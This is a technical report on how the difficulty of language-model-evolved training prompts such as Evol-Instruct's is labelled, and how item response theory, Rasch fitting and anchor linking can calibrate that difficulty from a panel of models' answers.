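# Calibrating the difficulty of synthetically evolved training prompts

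## Evolved prompts and why their difficulty matters

An evolved prompt is a training request that one language model has written by revising an earlier request, usually with instructions to make it harder. Developers use these prompts to train other language models. They start with a set of seed prompts and run the revision in rounds. Each round rewrites every prompt in the set once, so a prompt from the fourth round may have been revised four times. Each kind of change that the rewriting model may make, such as adding a constraint, is called a rewriting operation.

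Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) presented Evol-Instruct, the best-known method of this kind, in *WizardLM*. Their example is a chain of rewrites that starts with "1 + 1 = ?". One rewrite turns this into "1/(sqrt(2) + 4^2) = ?". Another turns the formula into a few lines of Python that pick a random whole number x between 1 and 10, and the task is to compute 1/(sqrt(x) + x^2).

The third of these prompts is longer than the first and takes more notation to follow, but those features do not show that it is harder. A small child can answer the first and not the second, though anyone with a calculator can get the second's answer, 0.057, in a few seconds. The third has ten possible answers because x is random, so it is a mistake to reply with a single number or to mark a reply against one. The expression would also stop with an error if someone ran it as written, because the caret does not mean "to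 the power of" in Python. Another branch of the same illustration includes the question of how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum, where sound does not travel. Models may well fail prompts like these because the prompts are faulty (ambiguous, unanswerable or wrongly marked) rather than hard.

### Where prompts enter training

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful, and it uses prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Nathan Lambert, divides post-training into three methods, which have different requirements for prompts.

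In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each prompt with a good answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable, so the model learns by imitation. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, recounts that hired labelers wrote the first answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. With evolved prompts, a model commonly writes the answers as well as the prompts. In Evol-Instruct, the same model does both, so if it makes a prompt too hard for itself to answer, the student model may learn to imitate a wrong answer.

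Preference training starts with a person, or another model, comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers use these comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and Lambert describes preference data as a proxy for one. Developers usually then train a reward model, which learns from many comparisons to score any answer. The language model then produces its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. (Direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative, updates the language model from the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model.) Much of alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as people want, takes this form.

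Once a reward model exists, a developer may need to supply only prompts. For example, the final stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with human preference labels. The recorded answers and labels are not used during training. The model writes a new answer to each prompt, and an openly available reward model scores it.

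The newest of the three methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program replaces the reward model and checks each answer, either by testing the code the model wrote or by comparing its final number with the known solution. *What Broke &amp; Why* (Verma, 2026) sums up the three methods as teaching form, then taste, then judgment. Difficulty matters most visibly in the last. The model typically tries each prompt several times, and training favors the attempts that passed. If all the attempts pass or all fail, a pass-or-fail check shows no difference between them for training to use, and the computing time spent on that prompt is largely wasted.

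People used to write most of these prompts. Xu and colleagues gave several reasons for using a model instead: human writing is slow and expensive, writers tire, and people write mostly easy or moderate instructions and few difficult ones. But the evidence for the last point comes from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, so the prompts came from ordinary users rather than paid writers. And in *WizardLM* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, ChatGPT judged how difficult each prompt was. The case for making prompts harder therefore relied from the start on one particular way of measuring difficulty.

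The economic case for synthetic prompts has grown stronger since. Alpaca, a training set from 2023, grew from 175 human-written seeds to 52,000 examples, and Evol-Instruct expanded those to 250,000 in four rounds. Lambert puts Alpaca at roughly 10 million tokens (word pieces) of training text and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set from 2025, at around 10 billion. No staff of human writers produces that much text. Models now also write prompts to fill gaps in a collection. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tulu 3, a widely used public training set, began with real user requests and existing specialist data, and that GPT-4o then wrote prompts for what was still missing in instruction following, mathematics, coding and safety. Lambert thinks people are still needed at the edge of what models can do and for establishing the right answer. Both needs are greatest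 for hard prompts.

### Four things called difficulty

When developers describe a set of prompts as difficult, they may mean any of four quantities.

Intended difficulty is the difficulty the generator was supposed to produce. In Evol-Instruct, the rewriting model is told to make a prompt "a bit harder to handle" for systems such as ChatGPT. The instruction doesn't specify how much harder, so intended difficulty has to be measured by the number of rewriting rounds. A third-round prompt should be harder than a second-round one.

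Rated difficulty is a judgment that a person or a model makes from reading the prompt, without watching anyone attempt it. The judge in *WizardLM* gives one score from 1 to 10 for "difficulty and complexity" together, without reasons, and its instructions don't describe what a 4 or a 7 looks like. Djuhera and colleagues had a Llama model label the prompts in two large public training sets on a verbal scale that runs up to "very hard", where "hard" means that a prompt involves complex reasoning or specialized knowledge. Ratings take little effort to produce, so developers can attach one to each of a million prompts.

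The third quantity, the pass rate, is the share of one model's sampled answers to a prompt that a judge accepts. It depends on the prompt, the model and the judge, and it changes as the model learns. A program can mark arithmetic, but a person or another model has to judge answers to an open-ended request with six constraints. Adding constraints is one of the standard rewriting operations. *Rufus-Air* kept instruction-following prompts out of its reward-model stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints.

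Estimated difficulty comes from a panel, a set of models that all answer the same prompts. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses their successes and failures to estimate every model's ability and every prompt's difficulty together. It expresses both in logits, the logarithm of the odds of success. The advantage of estimated difficulty is that it places each prompt on a scale shared by the whole panel, whereas a pass rate describes one model's performance on the prompt.

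A question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows how these can differ. Somebody wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car must be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the question easy because it takes no specialist knowledge, only noticing one unstated fact. It would hardly count as hard by the "complex reasoning or specialized knowledge" standard either. No model had rewritten the question, so its intended difficulty, if it has one, is that of a seed prompt.

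Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each of 53 models the question ten times, with a forced choice between the two answers. GPT-5 got it right seven times, a pass rate of 0.7. The later GPT-5.2 and 32 other models never did, while five models were right every time. In total, 106 of the 530 answers were correct, exactly a fifth, so the odds were four to one against a correct answer. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so a crude estimate would place the question 1.39 logits above the ability of a typical member of the panel. The estimate is crude because we can't tell from one question whether it is hard or the panel is weak, and because it treats the models as alike, which they plainly weren't. A proper estimate needs the same models' answers to many other questions. Of 10,000 people given the same forced choice, 71.5% chose to drive.

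Most of the models that tried this question failed it, although its readers call it trivial, and two models from the same company got opposite results. A developer who sorted prompts by rating would have classed it as easy, while one who used GPT-5.2's pass rate would have discarded it as impossible.

A correct answer can also be misleading. On a first single run, Perplexity's Sonar picked "drive" after a muddled argument about the energy that goes into the food walkers eat. On the ten repeats it made the same argument and picked "walk" every time. Li and colleagues argue more generally that a model may answer "drive" because it accounts for the need to bring the car, or because it tends to choose driving whenever it is asked this kind of question. Both models would get full credit on the original question, so telling them apart requires a changed version in which the person is going to the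 car wash to buy a gift card.

Developers have since replaced many of these early 2026 models, but the weakness persisted in the next releases. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 questions built around impossible or self-defeating plans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. That figure doesn't represent the difficulty of everyday questions, because Wu and colleagues had a model rewrite the questions repeatedly, tried each version on a strong reasoning model, and kept versions that made it fail. They selected questions by pass rate, whereas Evol-Instruct only asks a model to make prompts harder.

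### The test designer's problem

People who write examinations faced this problem long before language models existed. Testing programs store each question or task, called an item, in an item bank along with what they know about it, especially its difficulty. They must keep adding new items because test takers share old ones, which makes those items easier than they should be, as *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) explains. But a new item has no record of examinees' answers, and its writer's opinion is not enough to establish its difficulty. Expert ratings agree only moderately with the difficulty that examinees' answers reveal, according to the literature that *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews.

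The traditional remedy is a field test: the program gives the new items to real test takers before the items count toward anyone's score, and studies the answers. Often it slips them into a live examination. Each examinee gets some items of known difficulty, which determine the score, and some new ones picked at random, which serve only to teach the program about the items. The step from answers to difficulty values on a common scale is calibration. (Machine-learning researchers also use that word for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which is a separate subject.)

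Field tests are slow and expensive. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, note that deciding whether to accept, revise or reject newly tried items can take several months or even a year. Testing programs accept this delay and expense, they explain, because an item that is far too easy or far too hard gives little information about who is more able, and a bank needs enough items at every level to measure weak and strong examinees equally well. Adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses the next item to suit the examinee, cannot choose well if the difficulty values are wrong. Some programs also have many items. The practice version of the Duolingo English Test had 3,290 yes/no vocabulary items when *AutoIRT* (2024) examined it. That study also covers the "cold start", in which a new item has no responses yet and the program must guess its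 difficulty from its content.

An evolved prompt is like a cold-start test item. It was generated with a target difficulty, and a judge model may have rated it, but nobody has yet seen how models do on it. Giving it to a panel of models is a field test, and costs far less than one run by a school system, since a model can answer the same question ten times without remembering its previous attempts. The analogy is limited because an examiner wants to measure test takers without changing them, while a developer wants the prompt to change the model. A difficulty value that was right at the start of training may therefore be out of date by the middle. A prompt that doesn't help with measurement can also still be useful for training. If every model fails it, an examiner learns nothing about which model is better, but a correct worked answer could still teach all of them something in supervised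 fine-tuning.

Evolved prompts raise three questions. Do they vary in difficulty as their makers intended, or do the extra rounds add something else, such as length or flaws? Do they resemble what people really ask, in kind and in difficulty? And what happens to training that relied on their intended or rated difficulty, particularly alignment training, when that differs from the difficulty inferred from models' answers? This report calls that gap difficulty miscalibration. Few researchers have applied test theory directly to evolved prompts. Much of the relevant evidence comes from exam questions, benchmarks and other kinds of synthetic problem, and it may not all carry over.

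## How language models rewrite prompts to make them harder

Xu and colleagues released Evol-Instruct in April 2023. Most later methods are variations on its loop of rewriting prompts, answering them and discarding failed rewrites.

They started from Alpaca's 52,000 examples and used ChatGPT throughout. In each round, their program took every prompt, picked one of six rewriting operations at random with equal probability, and sent ChatGPT the prompt with instructions for that operation. ChatGPT wrote the new prompt and then an answer to it. The program discarded rewrites that showed signs of failure and passed the rest on to the next round. Four rounds can produce at most 208,000 rewrites, so the final collection of 250,000 must include the original examples. If no rewrites had been discarded, the total would be 260,000. The program therefore seems to have discarded only about one rewrite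 in twenty, though the published total is a round number and the real share could be somewhat different.

### Six operations and four discard rules

Five of the operations, which Xu and colleagues call in-depth, are meant to make a prompt harder. ChatGPT may add a constraint, widen or deepen the question, replace general concepts with more specific ones, require several explicit reasoning steps, or add input in another form, such as a table, a formula or code. (This last operation produced the Python fragment in the chain from "1 + 1 = ?".) The sixth operation, in-breadth, is meant to add variety. ChatGPT uses the old prompt as inspiration for a new one on a rarer subject, with about the same length and difficulty.

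Xu and colleagues wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they expected a collection full of extremely complex prompts to harm the trained model. The in-depth instructions therefore call for a prompt that is only a bit harder, with just 10 to 20 extra words. But limiting the number of added words doesn't reliably limit the added difficulty. Replacing 91 in "Find the prime factors of 91" with a suitable 1,000-digit number puts the problem beyond any existing computer without adding a word. Adding "Answer in a friendly tone and mention at least one animal" uses 11 words and makes hardly any request harder.

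The program discarded a rewrite in four cases:

- ChatGPT judged that it added no information to the original.
- ChatGPT's answer contained the word "sorry" and was under 80 words long.
- The answer consisted only of punctuation and very common words.
- The rewrite had copied phrases from the instructions, such as "rewritten prompt".

After a failure, the earlier version of the prompt went back into the pool unchanged and had another chance in the next round.

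Not everyone who uses the method applies all four rules. Argilla marked the first rule "NOT IMPLEMENTED" in the code of its popular open-source version. Without that rule, a rewrite that only rewords the prompt it came from can be counted as harder.

The "sorry" rule matters most for difficulty. Xu and colleagues took a short apology as a sign that ChatGPT was struggling with the prompt, so the rule removes prompts that seemed too hard for ChatGPT in 2023. A stronger model might have answered many of them. The rule also misses cases where ChatGPT didn't know the answer but wrote 200 confident words anyway, so those prompts stayed in the collection with wrong answers.

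The rule also removes prompts that aren't hard. A request for a two-line apology to a customer could easily trigger it, and so could a faulty prompt. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the seed prompt asks the model to classify a dog, a cat and an ant. The rewrite asks for seven categories and a long list of criteria, but leaves out the three animals. The model replied that it was sorry, but there were no objects to classify. Xu and colleagues' rule would treat that prompt the same as one that was too difficult.

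### Why the round number is a poor label

The round number serves as the measure of intended difficulty, but only five of the six operations, the in-depth ones, are meant to raise difficulty. A chain of four rounds has a (5/6)^4, or about 48%, chance of drawing an in-depth operation every time. About 39% of chains draw three in-depth operations, 12% draw two, and the rest draw one or none. So even if ChatGPT followed every instruction perfectly, more than half of the prompts labeled "round four" would have had fewer than four attempts to make them harder.

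Failed rewrites lower the figure further. If one rewrite in twenty fails at random, only about 39% of chains get four successful in-depth rewrites. Failures probably aren't random, though. When a prompt is near the limit of what ChatGPT can answer, ChatGPT is more likely to respond to the next rewrite with an apology. The prompt then goes back unchanged but still gets the higher round number, so the labels are probably least reliable for the hardest prompts.

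How much a round of rewriting changes a prompt also depends on the seed prompts. Zeng and colleagues had a model tag 100 prompts with their intentions and topics, and used the average number of tags as a measure of complexity. Evol-Instruct raised the average from 2.70 to 3.63 for Alpaca's general requests, an increase of about a third. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average rose from 4.82 to 4.90, which in a sample of 100 could easily be noise. The tag count measures how many things a prompt involves, not how hard they are, so the mathematics problems may still have become harder. But the figures do suggest that a round of rewriting changes the two collections by different amounts.

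### ChatGPT as the judge of its own prompts

Xu and colleagues' direct evidence that the prompts got harder is that ChatGPT's combined scores for difficulty and complexity rose over the rounds. ChatGPT had also written the prompts, and whether it apologized when responding to a prompt helped determine whether that prompt was kept.

The evidence is partly circular because ChatGPT presumably makes a prompt harder by adding whatever it treats as a mark of difficulty, and it likely looks for the same marks when it scores the result. If it greatly overestimates how much harder an essay becomes when it must mention three historical dates, that mistake would affect both the rewriting and the scoring, and the scores would rise as if the rewriting had worked. Combining difficulty with complexity makes this worse, because a prompt with six trivial requirements is more complex than a prompt with one.

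The scores are still useful as a check that the rewriting had an effect. If they had stayed flat, ChatGPT would have failed by its own standard, and there would be little reason to look further. They may also put whole rounds in roughly the right order, if ChatGPT's difficulty ratings are related to how often models fail. But they don't measure how much harder the later prompts are for any particular model. They also don't show that any given prompt got harder, because the average can rise while a large minority of prompts stay at the same difficulty.

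### Letting a model devise the operations

Evol-Instruct's operations were meant for general requests, and other subjects need different ones. For programming, *WizardCoder* (2023) added debugging and constraints on running time and memory. People had to devise these additions, but Zeng and colleagues used a model to do that work. In their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, the rewriting model lists ways to make the given prompt more complex, plans a combination of them, writes the new prompt (still adding only 10 to 20 words) and reviews it for anything unreasonable. A second model, the optimizer, checks the resulting chains of rewrites for problems and revises the rewriting model's instructions.

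The optimizer works from batches of 10 prompts and normally proposes five revisions at each of 10 steps. The rewriting model applies every revision to a separate set of 50 prompts and answers the rewritten prompts. The program keeps the revision with the lowest failure rate. With only 50 prompts, one failure changes that rate by two percentage points.

The weak point is how the program detects failures. It looks for telltale patterns in the answers, such as starting with "Thank you" and ending with a question mark. In one case, the rewriting model turned a request to define computer vision into a statement of the definition, and the reply was "That is correct!" followed by an offer of further help. These patterns catch rewrites that are no longer requests or have lost information, but a clear rewrite passes even if it is no harder than its parent. The selection therefore favors prompts that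 work, and the push for harder ones depends on the optimizer's reading.

That reading found real problems. Zeng and colleagues applied their first set of instructions to 200 GSM8K problems and listed what went wrong, including a category for rewrites that had become simpler. In one seed problem, Marcus will pay at most $130 for shoes and finds a pair for $120 with 30% off, and the solver must work out how much less than his maximum he spends ($46). The rewrite adds an original price of $171.43, states that Marcus saved $36.43 and concludes that he will buy the shoes. It is longer than the seed and has more numbers, but it no longer contains a question, and the answer it states is wrong.

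Later revisions required the rewriting model to test that the new problem was solvable and more complex, and to go back a stage if complexity had fallen. The model did this in the same reply in which it wrote the problem. No one attempted the problem, so the "test" was another rating based only on reading it.

### Planning first, and sometimes simplifying

*CodeEvo* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2025) separates designing a programming problem from writing it. One model, the Reviewer, receives an existing problem and a few keywords, such as "hash table" or "recursion". It writes a short plan that sets out the concepts to combine, how they depend on one another, the intended complexity and the goal, and then writes the problem. A second model, the Coder, produces a solution with tests, the system runs them, and the Reviewer judges the outcome. The Coder can repair its work up to three times.

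If the solution passes, the Reviewer plans a harder problem based on this one. If it fails, the Reviewer plans a simpler variant, which enters the collection if the Coder can solve it, and the chain ends there. CodeEvo treats a failure as a sign that the last step was too large, whereas Evol-Instruct could only put the parent prompt back.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless label difficulty by counting rounds. In their collection of 100,000 examples, seeds and first-round problems are Easy, second-round problems are Medium, and those that remain after at least three rounds are Hard. Hard examples make up 17% of the collection.

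One of CodeEvo's own examples begins with a seed problem about whether a six-character string is the name of a past programming contest, which means any name from ABC001 to ABC349 except ABC316. The first rewrite adds a requirement to handle invalid input, although the input is guaranteed to be valid. The second adds a special output for contest numbers divisible by 7. The third drops that rule and specifies the message for invalid input. These appear to be successive rounds. If they are, the last problem qualifies as Hard, although a beginner could solve it in a few lines. One chain can't represent the whole collection, and five people with programming experience rated CodeEvo's problems harder on average than Evol-Instruct's.

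When Sun and colleagues used mid-sized models, the share of new problems that passed all the checks fell from round to round. They attribute this to the problems getting harder and approaching the limit of what the Coder could solve. That may well be right, but contradictions that build up over several rewrites would produce the same decline, because the Coder can't solve a contradictory problem either.

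### Rewriting methods in 2025 and 2026

Evol-Instruct's original operations are still used, often as a baseline for newer methods. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning on requests whose answers no program can check, applies them in a single pass before training. It calls this approach "policy-unaware" because the rewriting ignores what the model in training can already do. Another of its baselines, EVA, takes the model's ability into account when selecting prompts, using the gaps between reward-model scores for the model's own answers. It then rewrites the selected prompts with Evol-Instruct's templates.

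Other developers have replaced the operations. *Tag-Evol* (2025) uses knowledge tags drawn from the seed prompts instead of a fixed list. In *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026), Ye, Yin and colleagues argue that instructions such as "make this problem harder" often yield near-duplicates. They have a model either combine algorithmic skills that no existing problem combines or increase a specific quantity, such as the size of the input or the depth of a tree. They keep a problem only if the model in training solves it on some attempts and fails it on others. *VeriEvol* (2026), which covers mathematics questions about images, keeps the name Evol-Instruct but adds a separate verifier to check the answers, so that they can stay reliable as the questions get harder.

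*BenchEvolver* (2026) has a model change the solution to a seed programming problem so that the old approach no longer suffices, and then write a new problem to fit. The new problem must pass consistency checks, and a panel of models must have a lower pass rate on it than on the seed. With GPT-5.4-mini as the rewriting model, this method produced at least one problem that met both requirements for 45 of 65 seeds, compared with 29 for a version that wrote the problem statement first, as Evol-Instruct does. Part of the advantage came from keeping a record of earlier attempts, since the solution-first method succeeded for only 37 seeds without it.

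Some current methods have aims other than general difficulty. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to make teaching materials, starts from slides made in real use and aims each round of variants at mistakes the previous version of the model made, such as overlapping chart labels. *EvoMCP* (2026), which covers models that use software tools, checks whether a rewritten task requires different actions or decisions from its seed. In one example, the seed asks for analysts' success rates at each of three forecast horizons, and the rewritten task requires pooling the observations first. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) turns problems that a model always fails into simpler ones it can learn from.

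Several recent studies measure pass rates after each round of rewriting, which Xu and colleagues did not do. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 500 tasks that a model completes on the command line. They ran 15 rounds at each of three settings for how much a rewrite could change, and gave three strong models eight attempts at each task. At the smallest setting, where a rewrite alters one step of the expected solution, pass rates fluctuated and never reached zero. Later edits sometimes changed the same step as earlier ones and partly undid them. At the two larger settings, pass rates fell steadily to zero, although every task had a working reference solution. These are long practical tasks, so the results may not apply to ordinary requests. But Evol-Instruct's limit of 10 to 20 words also keeps edits small, and its instructions don't prevent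 one round from undoing another.

Difficulty can rise in every round of rewriting but by different amounts. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026), which evolves research questions for a benchmark, found that the chains of reasoning lengthened quickly in the first five rounds and more slowly after that, while the questions continued to branch into more parallel parts. Models' scores fell overall over the rounds. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* (2026) reports DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on problems grown from a fixed set of seeds. In one variant of the method, accuracy fell from 100% to 94, 85.5, 77.5, 68.5, 63.5, 62 and 59% in successive rounds. In a rough conversion to logits, the drop from 94% to 85.5% is almost one unit, while the last two drops total about 0.2.

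## Estimating difficulty from the answers of many models

If a developer tries first-round prompts on one model and third-round prompts on a much better one, the pass rate may go up even though the prompts got harder. Item response theory avoids this confusion by estimating the models' abilities along with the prompts' difficulties.

### From odds to difficulty

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Suppose each model has a strength, each prompt has a resistance, and the odds of a correct answer are the strength divided by the resistance. A model of strength 6 then has odds of 3 to 1 on a prompt of resistance 2, so it succeeds three times out of four. Logarithms turn the ratio into a difference. If θ (ability) is the logarithm of the strength, b (difficulty) is the logarithm of the resistance, and P is the probability of a correct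 answer, then

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b

and solving for P gives the usual form:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty passes half the time. A model one logit above that difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model two logits above it passes 88%.

Under this formula, a rewrite that is one logit harder than its parent is one logit harder for every model, weak or strong. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calls this property specific objectivity and uses the Rasch model because more elaborate formulas weaken it. The property would let a developer describe how much harder a rewrite is with one number for all models, though real models behave this way only roughly.

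In an invented example, a model of ability 0 tries a seed prompt and three rewrites evolved from it, many times each. Because θ is 0, each b is minus the logarithm of the odds of success. For the seed, the odds are 0.88/0.12, or 7.33, so b is −1.99.

| Version | Pass rate | b | Gain in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.88 | −1.99 | |
| Round 1 | 0.73 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| Round 2 | 0.62 | −0.49 | 0.51 |
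| Round 3 | 0.60 | −0.41 | 0.08 |

(The gains are calculated from the unrounded values.) The pass rate falls by 15 points in the first round and 11 in the second, but in logits the first drop is twice as large, because the odds fall from 7.3 to 2.7 and then only to 1.6. The third round adds almost no difficulty.

### Discrimination, guessing and faults

The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every prompt. The two-parameter model drops that assumption by adding a discrimination, a:

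P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a prompt's discrimination, a, is 2, a model with ability one logit above the prompt's difficulty passes 88% of the time, compared with only 62% if a is 0.5. When a is near zero, strong models do hardly better than weak ones, which can happen when the prompt is faulty.

Multiple-choice questions also need an allowance for guessing. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use the three-parameter model, in which c is the pass rate of a very weak model:

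P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four answer options, the guessing parameter c might be 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty would pass 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Guessing the answer to an open-ended evolved prompt is nearly impossible, but a judge that accepts any fluent answer has the same effect as a high c.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also adds an upper limit, called feasibility. It replaces the 1 in (1 − c) with d, the highest pass rate an excellent model can reach. This is useful for faulty prompts. If the answer key is wrong, even excellent models will keep failing, so d is low. Without d, the formula can only account for those failures by making b larger.

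This happens in practice. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 exam-style questions. Other researchers had already checked 5,984 of the questions for errors, and the 374 they flagged had an average difficulty of +1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. These were exam questions, but a similar gap among evolved prompts could be mistaken for a real gain in difficulty. If a round of rewriting spoiled 4% of the prompts, making them look two logits harder, and left the others as hard as before, the average b would rise by 0.08, which is the whole of the third-round gain in the example.

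The formula with the most parameters isn't always best, because each parameter has to be estimated for every prompt from however many models there are. Zhou and colleagues fitted four per question to the answers of 12 models. When they refitted on random subsets of the questions to test stability, the difficulty estimates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.95, but they didn't change the models, so it isn't clear what another dozen would have given. Discrimination causes a particular problem because b becomes a ratio with the slope in its denominator, so b can take almost any value when the curve is nearly flat. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) analyzed MMLU subject by subject in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* and found that 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had a slope of zero.

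In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of which formula to use. They collected the answers of 172 language models to 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, hid a fifth of the answers, and fitted the Rasch model to the rest. They then predicted the hidden answers and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random predictions score 0.5 on average. The Rasch model, with a single ability per model for all 22 datasets, averaged 0.83. Adding discrimination and guessing parameters didn't improve the score, which they attribute to the limited number of models. Giving each model a separate ability for each dataset raised the average to 0.87.

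So the Rasch model was enough for prediction, though questions may still differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. Even a panel of this size was too small for the extra parameters to improve predictions. Many questions had far fewer than 172 answers, since not every model had tried every dataset. A developer with 40 models should probably start with the Rasch model too, and look separately for prompts that strong models fail more often than expected. The choice between the Rasch and two-parameter models does matter somewhat, since Paquin and Jain's difficulty estimates from the two correlated at 0.89.

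### Fitting the table, and how far to trust one prompt

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. Each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail, or the number of passes if the model tried the prompt several times. The models' abilities and the prompts' difficulties are all unknown, so the program has to estimate them together.

In the Rasch model, a prompt's best b is the value at which the expected number of passes, the sum of P over the panel, equals the actual number. A model's best θ is the value at which its expected number of passes over all the prompts equals its actual number. The program guesses the abilities, solves for the difficulties, uses those to solve for the abilities again, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Takayama and Shimizu alternate in this way and also estimate a discrimination for each prompt. Statisticians worry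 that this joint estimation can be biased when there are many abilities to estimate, so Paquin and Jain averaged over the abilities instead. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on their nine-model panel and found almost identical orders of difficulty, with rank correlations of at least 0.991.

How much does one answer reveal about b? If the model was almost certain to pass, very little. Under the Rasch model, the Fisher information in one answer, a standard measure of how precisely it pins down the unknown number, is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a pass. It is highest at 0.25, when the chance is even, and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9. The information from different models adds up, and the standard error of b is one divided by the square root of the total. (The two-parameter model multiplies each answer's information by a².)

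If 40 models each answer the third-round prompt once, each with a chance of success near 0.6, the total information is 40 × 0.24 = 9.6, which gives a standard error of about 0.32. An estimate of −0.41 is therefore compatible with a true value of −0.7 or −0.1. The difference between this prompt and its parent has a larger standard error, about 0.46, so a gain of 0.08 is too small to detect in a single chain.

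The gain can still show up in an average. With 130 chains, the standard error of the mean gain falls to 0.04, so a mean of 0.08 is two standard errors from zero. This assumes that rewriting adds the same difficulty in every chain, which it surely doesn't. If the true gains had a standard deviation of 0.5, reaching the same standard error would take nearly 300 chains. Needing that many is a serious obstacle to labeling individual prompts, but not to judging a whole round, because developers have plenty of prompts.

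Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) provide a check on the arithmetic in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. They had 17 models grade students' answers to science questions, and treated each answer as an item that a model could grade correctly or not. They then simulated new data from the fitted statistical model, estimated the difficulties again, and found a typical error of 0.50 logits. The formula gives 0.49 for 17 models that each have a 50% chance of grading an item correctly. The close match is partly luck, because their method also pulls extreme estimates toward the average. When they split the real panel of models into random halves, the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.79, which is good enough for sorting items into broad bands.

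### Putting every round on one scale

The Rasch formula depends only on the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and the program must set one. Some programs set the average difficulty to zero, while Wang and colleagues set the average ability of the panel to zero.

If a developer calibrates the seeds and the three later rounds separately, setting the average difficulty to zero each time, the averages can't show whether rewriting made the prompts harder. If the chain in the example is typical, the rise in difficulty shows up instead as a drop in ability. The same panel seems to have an average ability of 1.99 on the seeds, 0.99 on the first round, 0.49 on the second and 0.41 on the third. Setting the panel's average ability to zero instead avoids this if the panel stays the same. But a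 developer may well bring in stronger models for the later rounds because the old ones fail too often, and then the improvement in the panel cancels some or all of the rise in difficulty.

The simplest repair is to have the same models answer the prompts in every round and to fit all the answers together. If there are too many answers to fit at once, they can be split into parts and linked through the shared models. Li and colleagues used this linking method on five benchmarks, with answers from more than 3,000 models. They divided the questions into sets of at least 100, calibrated each set separately, and then shifted and stretched the scales so that the models' abilities had the same mean and spread on every scale. With the Rasch model, shifting the scales is enough.

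If no single panel has answered every prompt, anchor prompts that all the panels answer can still put the difficulties on one scale. Suppose two panels answer the same 50 anchors, and the anchors' average difficulty is −0.6 for the first panel and −1.4 for the second. Because the anchors are the same, the second panel must be 0.8 logits stronger, and adding 0.8 to its difficulties converts them to the first panel's scale. An evolved prompt with a difficulty of 0.2 for the second panel therefore has a difficulty of 1.0 on the first panel's scale.

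Wang and colleagues use anchors in a setting close to prompt evolution. For instruction following, they combined 823 plain requests with 83 "skills", mostly constraints that make a request harder to satisfy, and calibrated the difficulty of the resulting prompts on a fixed panel of nine models. A new model answers some of these anchors, whose difficulties stay fixed, so only its ability needs estimating. New prompts are given to the original nine models, which places them on the same scale. The prompts come from combining parts rather than from successive rounds, but the method doesn't depend on this. They kept a prompt only if at least one panel model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, a filter that is sensible for testing models but would need changing for prompt evolution. If a developer applied it to each round before comparing averages, it would remove the easiest seeds and the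 hardest rewrites, and so understate the rise in difficulty.

An anchor must also keep its difficulty, which even translation may change. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, under the two-parameter model, the difficulties of the same questions in different languages had an average rank correlation of only 0.48 on a mathematics benchmark and 0.47 on MMLU. Refitting on separate halves of the models gave strong agreement within each language, so noise isn't the main reason for the low correlations. A lightly reworded seed may therefore be a poor substitute for the original.

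An anchor's difficulty can also change even if its text stays the same. Alpaca's examples, the obvious anchors for Evol-Instruct, have been public since 2023, and newer models may have trained on them. That would make the anchors easier for the newer panel for a reason unrelated to general ability, so the shift would be too large and the evolved prompts would look harder than they are.

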